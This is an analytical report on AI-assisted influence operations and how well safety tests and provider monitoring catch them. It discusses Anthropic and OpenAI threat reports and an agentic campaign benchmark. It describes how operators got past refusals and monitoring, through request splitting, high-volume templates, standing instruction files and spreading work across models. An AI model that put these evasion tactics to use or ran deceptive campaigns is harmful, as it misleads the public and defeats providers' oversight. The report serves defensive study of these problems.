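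These are summaries rather than transcripts, so some operators may have escalated gradually without Anthropic mentioning it. People do break requests into smaller steps for other kinds of misuse. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI found Russian-language users asking for step-by-step coding help with malware after ChatGPT had blocked their direct requests.

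### Templates, standing instructions and small decisions

Several of the operations also produced far more material than a test conversation could. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages. In Bangladesh, a program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and the operator collected at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories.

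An operator like this only has to find a template that the model accepts often enough, and doesn't have to persuade it in a conversation. If the model refused nine requests out of ten, a program that sent 1,000 requests would still collect 100 articles, unless the provider closed the account first. We therefore can't learn much about this kind of misuse from an appropriate response rate of 91% for conversations.

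Other operators relied on files that the model read in every session. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the file described the work as a coordinated operation to dismantle the organisation worldwide. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition provided its shared agent with lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The model could therefore have its instructions from the start of each session, whereas in a gradual test the user reveals the purpose late.

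Anthropic's election suite includes no standing instructions from an operator, but the company could add scenarios that start with them. Some could state the deception openly and others could describe the same work as marketing, which would show how much the label affects the model's responses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a commercial service ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude helped create the personas and write their comments, and it also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. Anthropic's summary mentions no refusals.

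A conversation test would be hard to build around such decisions. A person might ask whether to share an article, and a grader would find nothing objectionable in the answer. The harm comes from making the same kind of decision for a hundred accounts made to look independent.

The service's accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. This appears to have been deliberate, since the service aimed for persistence and mostly promoted moderate political views (The Hacker News, 2025). A test scenario about viral falsehoods would not cover this kind of campaign either.

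### What OpenAI has found

OpenAI has been publishing similar cases for years. In October 2024, it said it had disrupted more than twenty operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year, some of which involved hacking rather than influence. Its recent cases also include direct requests.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) explains that users in the first group wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and repeatedly asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The posts criticised American data centres. These requests resemble the one for five residents' voices in the referendum example, but these users apparently made them without leading up to them.

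The second group wanted short comments and cartoons about US tariffs and technology policy. According to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the group's users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. A grader who saw only the edited reports might take them for ordinary office work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* says OpenAI found virtually no uptake of the campaigns' content.

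In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. The users asked ChatGPT for posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The posts later appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook and other platforms. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

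A request to remove signs of one's native language is ambiguous, since an honest writer using a second language might want the same thing. The request becomes suspicious when the posts also promote one organisation and criticise Ukraine and Western governments, though a sincere supporter could hold those views too.

### Which operations get into a threat report

Companies can describe only the operations they detect, and they don't publish all of those. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Nobody can use published cases to estimate what share of operators make direct requests.

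Detection could also make direct requests look more common than they are. Suppose 100 operators state their purposes openly and another 100 proceed by small, harmless-looking steps. If a company catches 50 of the first group but only five of the second, 91% of the operators it catches will have been direct, although direct operators are only half of the total. Threat reports may therefore be most likely to miss the operators whom multi-turn tests imitate.

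Outside tips can reduce this problem, because they don't depend on the provider noticing a suspicious prompt. Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Both operators gave Claude fairly direct instructions. This is slight evidence that directness isn't just a result of how Anthropic searches, but two cases are too few to be sure, and OpenAI's methods may also be better at finding direct operators.

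The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 could provide a better record. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI opened an election centre on 29 October, where staff examine prompts that software has flagged as attempts to create false election material. Anthropic set up its own teams in San Francisco, New York and Washington. In mid-October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials feared AI-planned campaigns against the midterms, but that it wasn't clear whether any were under way.

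People who review flagged prompts can also see attempts that failed. If AI companies published how many of these attempts were direct, gradual or reworded after a refusal, test designers would have better evidence for choosing the simulated user's tactics. The count would still exclude operators whose prompts were never flagged.

### What a safeguard can see

Whether a provider notices an operation depends partly on how much activity it examines at once. Li and colleagues, whose survey describes multi-turn attacks as a loop, distinguish three levels of observation: a single turn, a whole session, and several sessions that the provider can link. Unlike the judge in a test, a safeguard in the finished product isn't given the attacker's goal.

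| Level | What the safeguard examines | What it could notice in the referendum example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | The latest message and reply | A request to make accounts look unconnected | Posts and personas that look harmless separately |
| Session | One whole conversation | That the invented residents and the posting schedule belong together | The same tasks in separate conversations |
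| Across sessions | Several conversations or accounts | That one customer created the residents in one conversation and the schedule in another | Work on another company's model or the operator's own computer |

The Kenyan requests were suspicious even within a single turn, because the operator said the posts should look spontaneous. The referendum example would require a safeguard that examines whole sessions. Multi-turn tests measure how well the model itself connects the requests.

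The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. A model has no access to a similar batch of stories that another account requested an hour earlier, unless someone gives it that information. The provider can compare the accounts and look for shared patterns in their behaviour. Anthropic found the 2025 service partly with tools that analyse large volumes of conversations for signs of misuse. The company's published election scores don't reflect such tools.

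Even comparing sessions may not distinguish an influence operation from ordinary marketing. In two of Anthropic's nine cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. The Kenyan operator used the same template for retail brands as for politics. A monitoring system that flagged every customer who requested fifty posts in different voices would therefore catch many honest agencies. It would need evidence of deception as well as volume, and finding that evidence would require examining many people's conversations.

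When an operator divides work between companies' models, no single provider can see all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement and notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Sometimes they need a second model because the first can't do part of the job. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write descriptions for images that Claude couldn't produce, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model.

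Each company then has only part of the evidence. One might see a set of political stories and the other a set of pictures, and neither account would show how the operator would combine them. OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows that sharing information can help. Social media platforms can also contribute, since Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once it goes live.

Open-weight models can express most of the political positions an operator might want, and they are even harder to monitor. An operator who ran one privately would not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's threat reports, except perhaps for work that needed a better model from one of those companies. A small number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that operators rarely use open-weight models.

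A developer could test divided work by giving its system the six referendum requests in one session, in six sessions from one account, and in six sessions from several accounts. One grader would judge everything the user had collected by the end. The second and third versions would test the whole product rather than the model, including whether account monitoring raised an alarm and how much the user had obtained by then.

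### Models that run the campaign themselves

In Anthropic's test on simulated social media, the model runs an entire campaign, opening accounts, posting and tracking results without a person prompting it at each step. Anthropic first ran the test before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, mainly because of the model's hacking ability.

With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and the company judged that both would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, explains that the simulated platforms moderated content and that the model faced opposition to its messages, so it had to do more than write posts.

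In July 2026, Anthropic made the test more demanding. The platforms now ban accounts and limit how often they can act, and the model has to keep the campaign going for several simulated weeks. The two scenarios stayed the same. One is an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other is a campaign of emotional messages to inflame divisions between social groups.

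The model now has to find a phone number and an email address to open an account. It can read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through. The three difficulty levels differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level, for a total of 48 runs per model. It publishes the median score, out of 32 points, for the eight runs at the highest level.

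| Helpful-only model | Reducing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in both scenarios. It scored half a point below Mythos 5 in one and 2.5 points above it in the other. Anthropic doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, so it's unclear whether these small differences would recur. The scores also don't measure how much models have improved since April, because the company changed the tasks and the scoring.

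Opus 5's score of 26 points, 81% of the maximum, measures how well the model carried out its assignment under the rubric, not the share of real campaigns in which it would succeed. Even a realistic set of simulated platforms can't show whether people would believe the posts or whether a real platform's investigators would find the accounts sooner.

The fully trained versions of these models refused to take part. Both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules, so the test resembles a single prompt that states its harmful purpose.

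The Malaysian operator divided the work differently, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build software that people used to manage the fake accounts. A model that refuses to run a campaign might still help build the tools for one. To test this, Anthropic could keep the simulated platforms but give the fully trained model its assignment in parts, starting with audience research and ordinary account management. The test would show how far the model got before it refused.

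### Ability, willingness and effect

The helpful-only scores measure a model's ability to do the work, while refusal tests measure whether it will do the work for a particular user. The two can differ completely, as when the helpful-only version of Opus 5 scored well on campaigns that the fully trained version wouldn't start. Neither kind of test measures a campaign's effect on the world.

A less capable model may be more useful to an operator if it is more willing to help. Writing fifty short posts about electricity prices doesn't require a model that can manage a campaign for weeks. An operator who already has staff, accounts and a plan may only need help with volume or translation. A model that scores low on the autonomous test could therefore still do the ordinary writing tasks in many of the threat-report cases.

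Help from a model doesn't guarantee an audience either. Most of the French network's articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan posts had reached real people outside the network. The company says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so some might have done better with more time.

By contrast, the radio operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating of the nine, although much of what it asked Claude to do was routine writing and administration. It already had a radio station, friendly Telegram channels and local news outlets. Anthropic found that the operations with the widest real reach generally distributed their content through state media outlets. In those cases, the operator's access to an audience probably mattered more than which model wrote the scripts.

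Reach is hard to measure. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but the operator's own software produced them and Anthropic couldn't verify them. The operator had also requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Counting such views as reach would treat fake activity as evidence that the campaign worked.

The Breakout Scale avoids some of this by measuring where content spreads, such as whether it crosses to other platforms or into the mainstream media. But *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale is less suitable for operations that don't need wide exposure, and gives the 2025 service as an example. The testimony written for the UN Human Rights Council may be another, because the only audience that mattered might have been a few diplomats, who would add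 little to a count of views.

Chatbots can also spread false claims to people who never saw the original post. Shortly before the midterms, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An influence operation could therefore gain credibility from a model that didn't help create it, and testing whether models will write propaganda wouldn't detect this.

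Even an accurate measure of reach wouldn't show how much difference the AI model made. The Kenyan operator might have published the original drafts without Claude's edits, and the Russian newsrooms would have broadcast something anyway. To estimate the difference, Anthropic and the social media platforms could compare how much a network published, and how many real people responded, before and after Anthropic closed the network's Claude accounts. If output fell by half and stayed there, the network had probably depended heavily on the model. If it recovered within a week, the operator had probably found another account, another model or a human writer.
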